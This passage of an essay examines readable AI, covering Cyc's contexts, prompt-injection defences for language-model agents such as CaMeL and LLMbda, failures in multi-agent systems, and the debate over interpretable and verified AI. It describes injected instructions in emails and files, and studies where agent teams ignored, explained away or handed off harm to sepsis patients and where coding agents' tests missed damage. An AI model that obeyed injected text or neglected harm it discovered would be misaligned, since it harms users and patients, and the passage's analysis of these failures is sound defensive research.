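It was also hard to decide which context each statement belonged in. If people chose the wrong one, Cyc could give wrong answers or fail to use a statement it already had. Choosing carefully took time and was distracting, so some people ignored the system and put everything into a few enormous contexts. Lenat wrote that statements within a context were shorter and easier to write, but that the work of choosing contexts had offset the gain.

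Lenat thought that changing the size of the contexts would not easily solve the problem. In large contexts, many of the assumptions matter to only a few of the statements, and the program has to search through a lot of irrelevant material. In small ones, people struggle to find the right place for a new statement, and the program has to import facts constantly. By 1998 Cyc had thousands of contexts. Lenat proposed describing each one by its position along twelve dimensions, including time, place, culture and topic, so that people could specify a context by adjusting settings and the program could find related contexts more easily.

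One of Lenat's examples is very close to Fodor's argument. Someone leaving for work finds a baby, a gun or a jackhammer on the doorstep. Their everyday context is now too small, and they will soon be thinking about the police. Lenat suggested treating this as several contexts active at once, connected by a few imported facts, with most of the reasoning staying within one. This would work well if only a few facts need to cross between contexts at a time. But the program still has to identify its facts about the police as relevant to a gun on the doorstep, and no context defined in advance for "leaving for work" would have included them.

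Cyc's builders also gave up *completeness*, the guarantee that a program will eventually find every conclusion that follows from its facts, because they wanted an expressive language and reasonable speed. Cyc used shortcuts where it could and general logical deduction only as a last resort. For instance, it answered "Are any ducks also elk?" by searching a tree of categories.

This makes Cyc's behaviour harder to predict from its contents. A reader may correctly work out that a conclusion follows from those contents, but whether Cyc reaches it also depends on the shortcuts, the time allowed and which contexts it can import from. There are also too many conclusions for anyone to list. VentureBeat's *How LLMs could benefit from a decades long symbolic AI project* reports that Cyc has tens of millions of hand-written rules and can generate tens of billions of new conclusions from them.

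### How far the evidence goes

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Marcus gave a much more favourable account. They wrote that Cyc had overcome the conflict between expressiveness and speed by reasoning in a very rich logic in real time. They also stressed that such a system can show every step of its reasoning and the source of each fact, and they listed reasoning within and across contexts among the abilities a trustworthy AI needs.

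A record of every step shows which facts the program used, so someone checking an answer afterwards can find a false one. But it can't show a relevant fact that the program missed because it was stored in another context, and it doesn't exist until the program has run.

Cyc's survival for decades shows that people can divide a very large body of common sense into contexts and keep working with it. Lenat credited contexts with making a system of that size possible. The reports from 1998 show that people still had to think about the other contexts whenever they placed a statement in one, and again whenever a wrong answer revealed an assumption that nobody had written down.

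These reports don't establish that Fodor was right. Some of the difficulty could have come from adding contexts to Cyc only after five years of putting everything in one pool, from writing the contents by hand, or from the limits of the computers of the time. A program that could assign statements to contexts and spell out assumptions by itself might be much easier to maintain, although it would still have to determine what was relevant.

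The later claims don't establish that he was wrong either, because almost everything known about how well microtheories worked comes from people who built Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the system as proprietary and closed, and suggests this may be why its ideas didn't spread. People now cite Cyc on both sides of the argument over readable AI. To learn whether the boundaries between microtheories worked, outsiders would need to know how often Cyc missed an answer because the necessary fact was in another context, and how often it gave a wrong answer because it used a fact from another context without that fact's assumptions.

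## Language-model agents: a general reasoner inside engineered software

Cyc's builders put boundaries inside the reasoner. Engineers who build on a language model can't easily do this, because the model's knowledge isn't sorted by subject, but they can put boundaries in the ordinary software around it.

An *agent* is a program that lets a language model act through *tools*, which are functions that do things like search the web, read a file or send an email. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe the usual loop, which in outline is:

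```
conversation = [developer's instructions, user's request]
repeat:
    reply = model(conversation)
    add reply to conversation
    if reply asks for a tool:
        result = run that tool
        add result to conversation
    otherwise:
        show reply to the user and stop
```

A programmer can read this loop in a minute and say what every line does except `reply = model(conversation)`. The model can call any available tool, in any order and any number of times. A reader can predict that the agent will never send an email if none of its tools can send one, but if it has such a tool, the loop doesn't determine when the agent will use it.

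### Instructions and data in one text

Most programs keep instructions and data apart. An email program, for example, stores a message and displays it. If the message contains the words "delete the old files", the program deletes no files, because none of its code treats a message as an instruction. A programmer can predict this without seeing the message.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that the agent's model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every email as one stream of text, and may act on any of it. A developer can add a note that the email is only data, but the note is more text in the same stream. Willison knew of no reliable way to make a model follow the instructions in one kind of text while safely applying them to another.

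Newer models are much better at telling instructions from data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 tests per model with stray instructions in the data. GPT-4.1 acted on the instructions in 36 per cent of the tests, Claude Fable 5 in 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none. They warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular tests, since larger and more persistent testing has found failures in every leading model. These results support an outcome prediction about typical use, but not a property prediction about every text the agent might read. Willison considers even 99 per cent a failing grade in security, because an attacker may look for the other 1 per cent.

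### Following one request through CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, restores the boundary outside the model. It has three parts:

- The *planner* is a language model that sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and never sees what the tools return.
- The *reader* is a language model that extracts information from untrusted text. It can return values but can't call tools.
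- The *interpreter* is ordinary software that runs the plan, calls the tools and keeps track of where each value came from.

In Willison's example, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The planner writes something like this:

```
email = get_last_email()
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", email)
send_email(to=address, subject="Meeting tomorrow",
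           body="A reminder about our meeting tomorrow")
```

The interpreter then goes through the plan line by line:

| Line | What happens | What the interpreter records or checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool fetches the email | `email` comes from outside, so it is untrusted |
| 2 | The reader finds an address in it | `address` comes from `email`, so it is untrusted too |
| 3 | The plan asks to send the reminder | Whether the policy allows this recipient |

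A *policy* is a small function that allows or refuses a tool call. Here, the policy allows emails only to trusted recipients. If the user has already approved Bob's address, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise, it can ask the user first.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) extends the design with checks made before a plan runs. It explains that the interpreter's records list a value's sources and permitted readers. CaMeL's developers call these records "capabilities", a word that seL4's developers use differently.

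In 2023, Willison proposed separating the planner from the reader. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that this wasn't enough, because the plan would still send the reminder to whatever address the reader returned. A policy can catch this by checking the interpreter's records.

### What someone can predict from the plan

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's main guarantee *control-flow integrity*. Only the user's request and other trusted information determine the plan, and the agent can't depart from it. Untrusted text may affect which branch of an `if` the interpreter takes, but it can't add a step that the planner didn't write.

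Someone who reads the three-line plan can therefore predict, without understanding either language model, that the agent will fetch one email, send at most one and delete nothing, whatever the email contains. Similarly, seL4's integrity theorem lets people know limits on what a program can do without reading the program's code.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the plan matches the request, or whether the reader picked the right Bob. Somebody also has to write and update the policies. Willison worries that people who get too many requests for approval will start approving everything.

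CaMeL also came without a proof that its interpreter tracks information correctly, and Garby and colleagues found gaps. One of them affects code like this:

```
over_limit = True
if balance <= 1000:
    over_limit = False
```

If the balance is 5,000, the interpreter skips the last line and so doesn't record that `over_limit` depends on the balance. But anyone who sees that `over_limit` is True can tell that the balance is above 1,000. The seL4 team had to handle a similar problem when proving confidentiality.

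Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, whose interpreter tracks such dependencies. They used the proof checker Lean to prove that a value's label always reflects what the value depends on, in the sense that changing untrusted inputs can't change the probabilities of trusted results. Like many such theorems, this one doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. It also doesn't cover values that a plan explicitly reclassifies as trusted.

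### What the boundary costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how many of 112 professional tasks agents completed with and without CaMeL, using no policies. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. The drop seems smaller for better planners, so much of it may be specific to current models.

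Policies can cost a lot more. Garby and colleagues gave agents 16 banking tasks three times each:

| Agent | Completed with GPT-5.2 | Completed with MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| LLMbda agent, checks always on | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 |

The LLMbda agent does better partly because its planner can *endorse* a value, or declare in the plan that a particular piece of untrusted data may be treated as trusted. Without endorsement, the agent's score with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26. An endorsement gives up some protection, but it is a line in the plan, so a reviewer can see where this happens.

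Some tasks can't be handled this way, however good the planner is. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that separating planner from reader can't work when the untrusted data itself specifies the steps, as in a request to follow the instructions in a file. Given such a task with policy checks off, CaMeL's planner sometimes wrote a loop that selected a tool based on the file's contents, with a branch for each tool. This made the plan an interpreter and the file its program. The plan was still fixed and readable, but someone who read it could no longer predict what the agent would do.

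The reminder to Bob shows a milder form of the problem. Suppose the latest email gives Friday as the new meeting day. The planner never receives this information, so the reminder still gives the wrong day. A better planner might include a step that checks for a new date, but there will be other relevant facts it has no step for, because, as Fodor claimed, any fact may turn out to matter. An agent can't let every fact it reads change its plan and also guarantee that untrusted facts won't. This limit comes from generality, so it would also apply to a general reasoner built from readable rules.

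### When each agent is secure but the system isn't

Many systems now use several agents, one of which coordinates the others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL's guarantee still holds in such systems. In their example, one agent looks up job applicants in a database and another sends messages. The coordinating agent gets a summary from the first agent and sends the second a request such as "send this summary to Julie", followed by the text of the summary.

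All three agents run CaMeL, and each follows its own plan. But the second agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it trusts text from the database. CaMeL's guarantee requires an agent's request to contain only trusted text, and the coordinating agent doesn't meet that requirement. The automatic brake that mixed metres and feet failed in the same way.

Control-flow integrity isn't a composable property of CaMeL agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, every hierarchy of two or more such agents can lose it if any tool returns untrusted data.

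Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two separate fields, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner can't see the data field. The plan for the whole system is then formed by inserting each agent's plan where another agent calls it, and only trusted information determines any of these plans. Performance on the 112 tasks fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Engineers could make the property composable because they could state exactly what had to be true at the boundary between agents.

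### Teams of well-behaved agents

Such a condition is much harder to state for good judgement. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used five Claude models to test whether a team of agents behaves as responsibly as one agent running the same model. In each team, a project manager split the work into eight modules, and eight coders wrote one module each.

In one task, the agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

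No program could meet both goals. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to catch 95 per cent. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100, or $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal mattered more. The researchers compared the share of sepsis cases that each program caught.

A second task was to recommend news articles, where the most viewed ones were mostly misinformation. The table shows how far teams fell short of a single agent on the safety goal, in percentage points:

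| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 lower | 3 lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 lower | 12 to 17 lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 lower | 12 to 17 lower |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Someone who had tested the single agent thoroughly, or even a team on one task, could not have predicted how a team would do on the other. On ten more tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, Opus 4.1 had a clear gap and most of the other models had smaller ones.

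Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. After the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

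They then tried changing how the teams worked. On the sepsis task, the estimated gains over an ordinary team were:

| Change | Gain in cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| A written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 |
| One coder responsible for the whole system's safety | 26.4 |
| Both the specification and the responsible coder | 31.8 |
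| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 |

The responsible coder could change any file. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The specification worked differently from the responsible coder. It seems to have made agents more cautious within their own modules, but it hardly changed how often they tested the complete program. The combination was also the most reliable on the news task, though with Opus 4.6 it closed only part of the gap.

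The agents were also told to control costs, so catching fewer cases isn't in itself a mistake. Teams also more often failed to find out what their program did to patients, which is stronger evidence of a problem. The sizes of these gaps apply only to the Claude models tested, and newer models may behave differently. Each coder could do its own module well while nobody was responsible for a property of the whole program. That cause is less specific to AI, and Srinivasan and colleagues cite similar failures in groups of people.

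*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found a related failure in ordinary programming. On one task, a team of agents produced worse code than a single agent at equal cost, and the loss was at a module interface that no agent owned. But teams weren't worse in general. In the longer runs, their code was structurally closer to the original developers' code than a single agent's was on almost every measure.

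### Do coding agents preserve a program's modules?

A coding agent can usually edit any file, so it can cross a module boundary whenever that looks like the easiest way to finish a task. Several studies from 2026 measured how a program's structure changes as agents keep editing it.

The quality of agents' code declines most clearly inside individual functions. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents write programs and then repeatedly extend their own code to meet new requirements. They measured what share of a program's complexity was in its most complicated functions, counting both branching and length. This share rose in 77 per cent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 per cent of 473 human-written projects over their histories. In one run, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Asking the agents for cleaner code improved their initial code but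 usually didn't slow the decline.

Complicated functions don't necessarily mean worse boundaries between modules. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, compared 74 Java projects that adopted coding agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of using them. They counted structural faults, such as groups of packages that all depend on one another. In the six months after adoption, the adopting projects grew by an extra 12.8 per cent, but the number of faults barely changed. Faults per line of code fell only because there was more code. Six months may be too short to detect damage that builds up slowly.

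A program's original design also affects how agents change it. Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, had Claude Opus 4.8 make the same 60 changes to two versions of a web application. New rules usually went into an existing function in the version built with the Spring framework, while each rule became a new function in a pipeline in the version built with OfficeFloor. When the agent had no advice about structure, the most-changed file received 34 per cent of the changes in the Spring version and 11 per cent in the OfficeFloor version. When the agent's instructions included the formula for scoring structure, the Spring figure fell to 12 per cent. The results for propagation cost, the average share of files that a change can reach, were too uncertain to show whether the two designs differed.

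Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, so an independent repeat would be useful. The study also reports that the Spring version did better on comprehension, cost and time. Its correctness results matter for both designs. Agents implemented each new rule correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, but late in the Spring runs without advice, the program passed every test for every rule so far at only 27 per cent of the checkpoints. With the scoring formula, which had improved the structure, the figure was 3 per cent.

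Agents' own tests often miss this kind of damage. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* looked at cases where an agent edited code that every input passes through and made it reject valid inputs for other features. In 14 of the 15 such cases in team runs, the agent had tested its edit, but never with an input that the edit rejected.

Damage can also stay hidden until someone changes the code later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an update to a program that reads timetables for scheduled jobs. The human developer defined a replacement for an outdated command once, for the whole module. An agent given the same task changed only the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests. Later code relied on the module-wide definition, so when an agent made an unrelated change to the agent-written version,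 8 of 10 tests failed. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found more generally that agents do worse on later changes when they build on agents' code than on people's.

Developers can write the boundaries down for agents, for example in a file with rules like "the client must not import from the server". Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 such rules against real projects. Existing code already broke 33 of them on the day they were written, so an agent that read both got conflicting guidance. New violations were rare, occurring in 0.29 per cent of changes made with an agent's help and 0.16 per cent of other changes. With only 14 violations in all, the difference could easily be chance.

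Checking the rules with ordinary software is more dependable. *ContextCov* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs a small function for handling file paths in the code editor VS Code. The agent might put the function next to the code that calls it, although VS Code's rules require such functions to be in the lowest layer. ContextCov turns written rules into checks on which files depend on which, so it can detect this kind of mistake whatever the agent's reasons were. Rules about what a module is responsible for are harder to check, so ContextCov uses a language model to judge those.

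The damage rates in these studies apply to the particular models tested, and better models may preserve structure much more reliably. But an agent that can make any change to a program needs access to all of it, and sometimes the right change is to move a boundary. A check can block every edit that crosses a boundary, but then someone has to decide when to change the check.

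## Proposals for a readable general AI, and the dispute over them

Engineers put checks around a language model partly because they can't read what it has learned. Some researchers hoped to avoid the problem by building a general AI out of parts that people could read.

In a 2013 survey for MIRI, Luke Muehlhauser explained why logic looked like a good basis for a readable AI. Every statement in a logic-based AI has an exact meaning, so people can search the statements for contradictions and can sometimes prove that the system meets a specification. Muehlhauser thought a logical AI with 200 rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he left open whether this would hold for 100,000 of each. People can at least calculate how strongly a Bayesian network supports a statement, while a logical system may have no such summary. He also warned that a Bayesian network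 whose nodes match no familiar concepts isn't necessarily clearer than a large neural network.

### Where the facts would go

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes posed a dilemma about whether the source code of a readable general AI would contain facts like "tires are usually black". A comment on Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) argues that if the code contains such facts, it needs so many that it becomes "horrifically complicated and inscrutable, because it's a complicated world". If it doesn't, the code has to define a learning algorithm that finds out about tires for itself. That algorithm may well be short and clear, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, which people who want a readable AI consider unreadable.

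Cyc's builders wrote the facts in, and they still learned of missing assumptions mainly from wrong answers. The other option looks roughly like this:

```
def learn(examples):
    weights = random_numbers()
    for text, next_word in examples:
        guess = predict(weights, text)
        weights = adjust(weights, guess, next_word)
    return weights
```

A programmer can explain every line of this code without knowing what the resulting program has learned about tires. The code doesn't mention them. The program stores what it learns in `weights`, part of its state, which depends on the examples.

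### Keeping part of a learner readable

One reply to Byrnes is that engineers should restrict how they build the system. People who want a complex object to be secure usually limit their methods from the start instead of trying to secure it afterwards. A programmer who avoids loops like Antihydra's can often prove that a program stops, but someone trying to prove the same about a program found on the internet may fail. On this view, it is a mistake to let training set billions of numbers freely and only then look for a proof about them.

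This is good advice, and seL4's developers followed it when they kept most of an operating system out of the kernel. But it describes what to avoid and doesn't provide a method that obeys the restrictions and can still learn about tires. Some defenders of the idea say only that such methods probably exist.

Another reply is that the algorithm could store what it learns in a known format. Each concept would have its own record, which would do a known job in a known way. Nobody could read a billion records, but the system would be locally inspectable, since anyone could look up the record for tires and see how the program would use it. But MYCIN's rules also had a known format, and Clancey could read all three of his rules about rain without foreseeing what they would do together. And if Fodor was right that any fact may bear on any other, a reader who looks up one record won't know which others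 to look up with it.

Others would make only the AI's goals readable. They divide the AI into a world model, which predicts what would happen, and a set of goals, which ranks the predictions. An AI that understands things people don't must have a world model that people can't fully follow, but its goals could still be short enough to read.

A written goal has to refer to things the program can recognise, though. Deep Blue's goal was checkmate, which a few lines of code can test for. "Nobody is harmed" is just as short, but a program can't use it without some way to recognise people and harm. In a system that learns, these concepts would be in the part that nobody can read, so the learned concept of a person could leave some people out and reading the goal would not reveal it.

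A trained system may also pursue something other than its training target. Wyeth points out that the target of a language model's initial training is completely clear, because the algorithm reduces the model's errors in predicting the next piece of text. But he doesn't think this fully describes what the finished model does, since training can produce a system with aims of its own. He suspects that the simplest algorithms capable of becoming intelligent would have this problem too. If he is right, someone could read an AI's goals in its source code and still be wrong about what it was trying to do.

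### The matrices or the world

A neural network stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called *matrices*. Yudkowsky and others often called these inscrutable and argued for building AI from something else. The blogger 1a3orn disagreed in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), arguing that networks are hard to understand mainly because of what they learn about.

An image network builds up detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes, then faces. Language covers far more than images do, because people write about things that exist, used to exist or could never exist. 1a3orn thought that obviously no other kind of model, trained on all human writing until it predicted text as well as GPT-4, would be simpler inside.

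1a3orn considered matrices easier to understand than any other known way to build a general intelligence. In a brain, neurons fire at different times, and measuring the strength of one connection can take a huge amount of work. A digital network runs in fixed steps, and researchers can copy or change any number in it. By 2023, they had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and had redirected a maze-solving program by changing a single set of internal values.

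This case rests partly on the claim that general intelligence probably requires a great many simple connected units. 1a3orn admits that the evidence, the failure of both evolution and engineers to find anything else that works, isn't proof. The point about the world is harder to rebut, but it concerns how much a model has to know, and knowledge can be arranged well or badly. Parnas's two index programs did the same job, but one was much harder to understand a part at a time. Two models could contain the same facts and differ just as much in how many of them a person must read to understand one. To answer 1a3orn, supporters of readable AI would have to find a learning method that produces the better arrangement and still predicts text as well as a language model.

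### What a label guarantees

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, doubted that logical and probabilistic models were readable in the first place. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, used a well-known example from Judea Pearl's work:

```
season ----> rain ---------> wet pavement ----> slippery pavement
   |                             ^
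   +-------> sprinkler ----------+
```

The diagram seems easy to understand, but Wentworth argues that this is mostly because of its labels. The program uses only the arrows and the probabilities, so it would calculate the same results if someone replaced every label with random letters. With different labels, the same diagram could describe sleep. The season affects the temperature of a person's bedroom and how much they exercise, both affect how well they sleep, and sleep affects how much they get done the next day.

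A label therefore helps only if it is accurate, and nothing in the calculation checks that. To find out whether a node called "tree" tracks trees, researchers would have to look at what it responds to, as they do with a neuron in a neural network. Wentworth suggests that we may even be lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled neuron means. MYCIN had labels of this kind, and it accepted a sample of amniotic fluid from a male patient because the program represented much less of the words' meaning than a doctor would understand.

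Several commenters on the post thought its title went too far. One argued that a probabilistic model that needs five unlabelled numbers to solve a problem is clearly easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000, but that people can't understand either if the model needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion. The commenter expected a general AI to be on the larger scale, and suggested that a better title would have said that logical systems can be giant inscrutable messes too.

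Another commenter defended structure for its own sake. If researchers found that a neural network was doing Bayesian inference on an enormous Bayesian network, the commenter argued, they would consider this a great advance even if they couldn't say what most of the nodes meant. Someone who builds a Bayesian network knows that structure from the beginning.

That is an advantage, because knowing the method is enough to predict some of the program's properties. A program that applies the laws of probability exactly will never rate "it is raining and the pavement is wet" as more likely than "it is raining", whatever its nodes mean. But knowing the method doesn't help anyone predict what the program will conclude about the weather.

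### Large systems that people understand

Wentworth has also argued that interpretability isn't composable, meaning that someone can understand every piece of a system and how the pieces connect without understanding the whole. He understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, how to write a compiler for it, and how to program and train a neural network, but he doesn't understand what goes on inside the trained network.

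The argument is against plans to divide the work into tiny portions, such as by hiring ten thousand researchers and giving each a small circuit of a network to explain. Wentworth points out that he could watch a single logic gate while a program ran and confirm that it did nothing suspicious. Checking every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop the program from being malicious.

Critics replied that even if understandable parts don't automatically make an understandable whole, engineers can choose to combine them so that they do, and often succeed. Wentworth's own example supports this up to a point. People understand computers from the transistor to the compiler because engineers designed an interface at each level, so someone writing Python can forget about transistors. Nobody designed interfaces for what a network learns in training, and Wentworth's understanding stops there.

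A commenter on Wentworth's 2022 post, who works on probabilistic programming, listed large models of the world that people have written by hand. Unity, which runs video games, models physical objects. Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates how epidemics spread. The commenter thought all three were far easier to interpret than learned networks, even if no single person could understand all of any one of them.

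These are good examples of local inspectability in big systems, but each covers a subject whose rules people had largely worked out before anyone wrote the program. People also can't tell how a particular epidemic will go just by reading GLEAMviz; they have to run it. And even carefully designed large systems can surprise their designers, as Amazon's DNS software did.

The commenter's opponent asked what would happen with a model of everything, including the colour of tires, the custom of not wearing white after Labor Day and the hunches that the physicist Edward Witten uses in mathematics. Such a model might be a billion times more complicated than existing programs that learn to recognise handwritten characters in a readable way, and many of its parts would correspond to things with no English name. The opponent agreed that a small readable model can be useful, but expected that any model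 simple enough for people to interpret would be too simple for general intelligence.

The two sides were arguing about a kind of program that nobody had built. The commenter admitted that *program synthesis*, in which a computer writes the model as ordinary code, was still at an early stage. AI can now write very long programs, so someone could try program synthesis on a much larger scale. But the fault in the AI-written translation of NetHack was hard to find even though each line was readable, and a model of the whole world written in the same way would probably be far longer.

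### Legg's theorem on prediction

Wyeth's case against a short, readable general AI draws on a mathematical result by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considered predictors, which are programs that guess the next digit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The *complexity* of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that writes it.

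Given any predictor, someone can write this program:

```
seen = []
repeat forever:
    digit = 1 - predictor(seen)
    write digit
    add digit to seen
```

The program runs the predictor to get its next prediction and writes the opposite, much as `contrary` did with the halting problem. Suppose the predictor starts with 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat. The program writes 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. The predictor gets every digit wrong, even though the sequence is simple enough for a child to continue.

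The program consists of the predictor plus a few fixed lines. If the shortest version of the predictor has length L and the extra lines have length c, the sequence's complexity is at most L + c. So every predictor of length L fails on some sequence that is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore be longer than about n − c. Legg also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than n can learn all of these sequences.

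Legg then proved that no one can identify the most powerful predictors by mathematical proof. Suppose someone could prove, for a large n, that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A short program could then go through all possible proofs in order until it found such a proof, and print the predictor. The program needs to contain only n and some fixed code, so it would be a very short description of the predictor. But a predictor that powerful can't have a description much shorter than n, so for large enough n this is a contradiction. Legg estimated that the limit is at around n = 1,000. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

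Wyeth applies this to language models. The algorithm that trains one is fairly simple, but the trained model that people use is extremely complicated and can itself learn new patterns from the text in front of it. He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until "it looks like noise". Starting from short code might then do little for safety. Wyeth calls his essay intuitive speculation and still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to safer algorithms.

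Another result in Legg's paper weakens the connection. Legg describes one short predictor that learns to predict every sequence for which some program can write the first n digits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n digits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next digit using the first program whose output matches. This is too slow to be practical, since after 100 digits it must try more than 10^30 programs. But it means that a long predictor is necessary only for sequences that are practically impossible to compute, and a useful AI doesn't need to predict those.

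Legg adds that his main argument still holds if complexity also includes computing time, because reversing a digit takes almost none. A very general predictor can therefore be short only if it is slow. This suggests that a practical general AI will contain a lot of material, whether its makers write it or the system learns it.

A long program can still be readable, just as anyone can follow most of the articles in a long encyclopedia. Legg's theorem sets a minimum length for a powerful learner's program but doesn't limit how clear each part can be, so it doesn't show that the program must look like noise. The theorem about proofs rules out proving that a predictor is extremely general, but it doesn't cover safety properties, so someone might still prove that the same predictor never writes to the disk.

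### Proving safety without reading the AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes surrounding an AI with three components instead of reading it. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

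One of their examples is an AI that does medical research. The specification could limit how much harm a molecule proposed by the AI may do. The world model would predict the molecule's effects in the body, and the verifier would have to show that they stay within the limit. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, since the guarantee depends only on the other components.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways around its precautions within a day. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued that engineers would need to verify what a general AI is trying to do. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, engineers would verify the effects of its actions, and its aims would matter less.

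The facts about the world now have to go into the world model, however, so Byrnes's dilemma applies there too. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody could write an accurate model of the economy or of human users entirely by hand. They suggest having AI write much of the model as readable code for human experts to audit. They also point out that the model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, so a model for checking an aircraft's controls can leave out the colour of tires.

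People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and very accurate, and they say such a model would be a general AI. They would instead give the verifier a set of actions a person might take and require it to prove that the specification holds for all of them. This avoids predicting what people will do, but it can make the system less useful. For example, a self-driving car that had to be safe whatever any pedestrian did could hardly drive past a crowded pavement.

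In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules to reason from. Even with such rules, he argued, it would be very difficult to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove anything strong about an AI acting in the real world. He found it puzzling that leading advocates had mostly dismissed limits that engineers had understood for decades. MIRI's survey quotes a similar 1993 warning from John Fox that a proof is only as good as its author's ability to foresee the conditions in which people will use the system.

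Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the point about biology more bluntly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that nobody knows the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA and that some of the proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favoured using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety. He expected anyone who built only verified tools to lose out to those who built generally capable AI.

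Dalrymple and colleagues agree with their critics that even perfect physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data. They answer that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for 1,000 steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least 0.999999^1,000, or about 99.9 per cent. If the chance of error is one in a thousand, the figure is only about 37 per cent. The arithmetic is sound, but it requires knowing the chance of error, which is hardest to estimate in situations that nobody has seen before.

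Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This inference seems hasty, because an AI needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a verifier has to cover everything that could go wrong, in advance, with a model that people trust. An AI could also have an accurate model of the world that no human expert could audit.

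Their best answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes people write those assumptions down. The list of assumptions behind seL4's proof shows how useful this can be.

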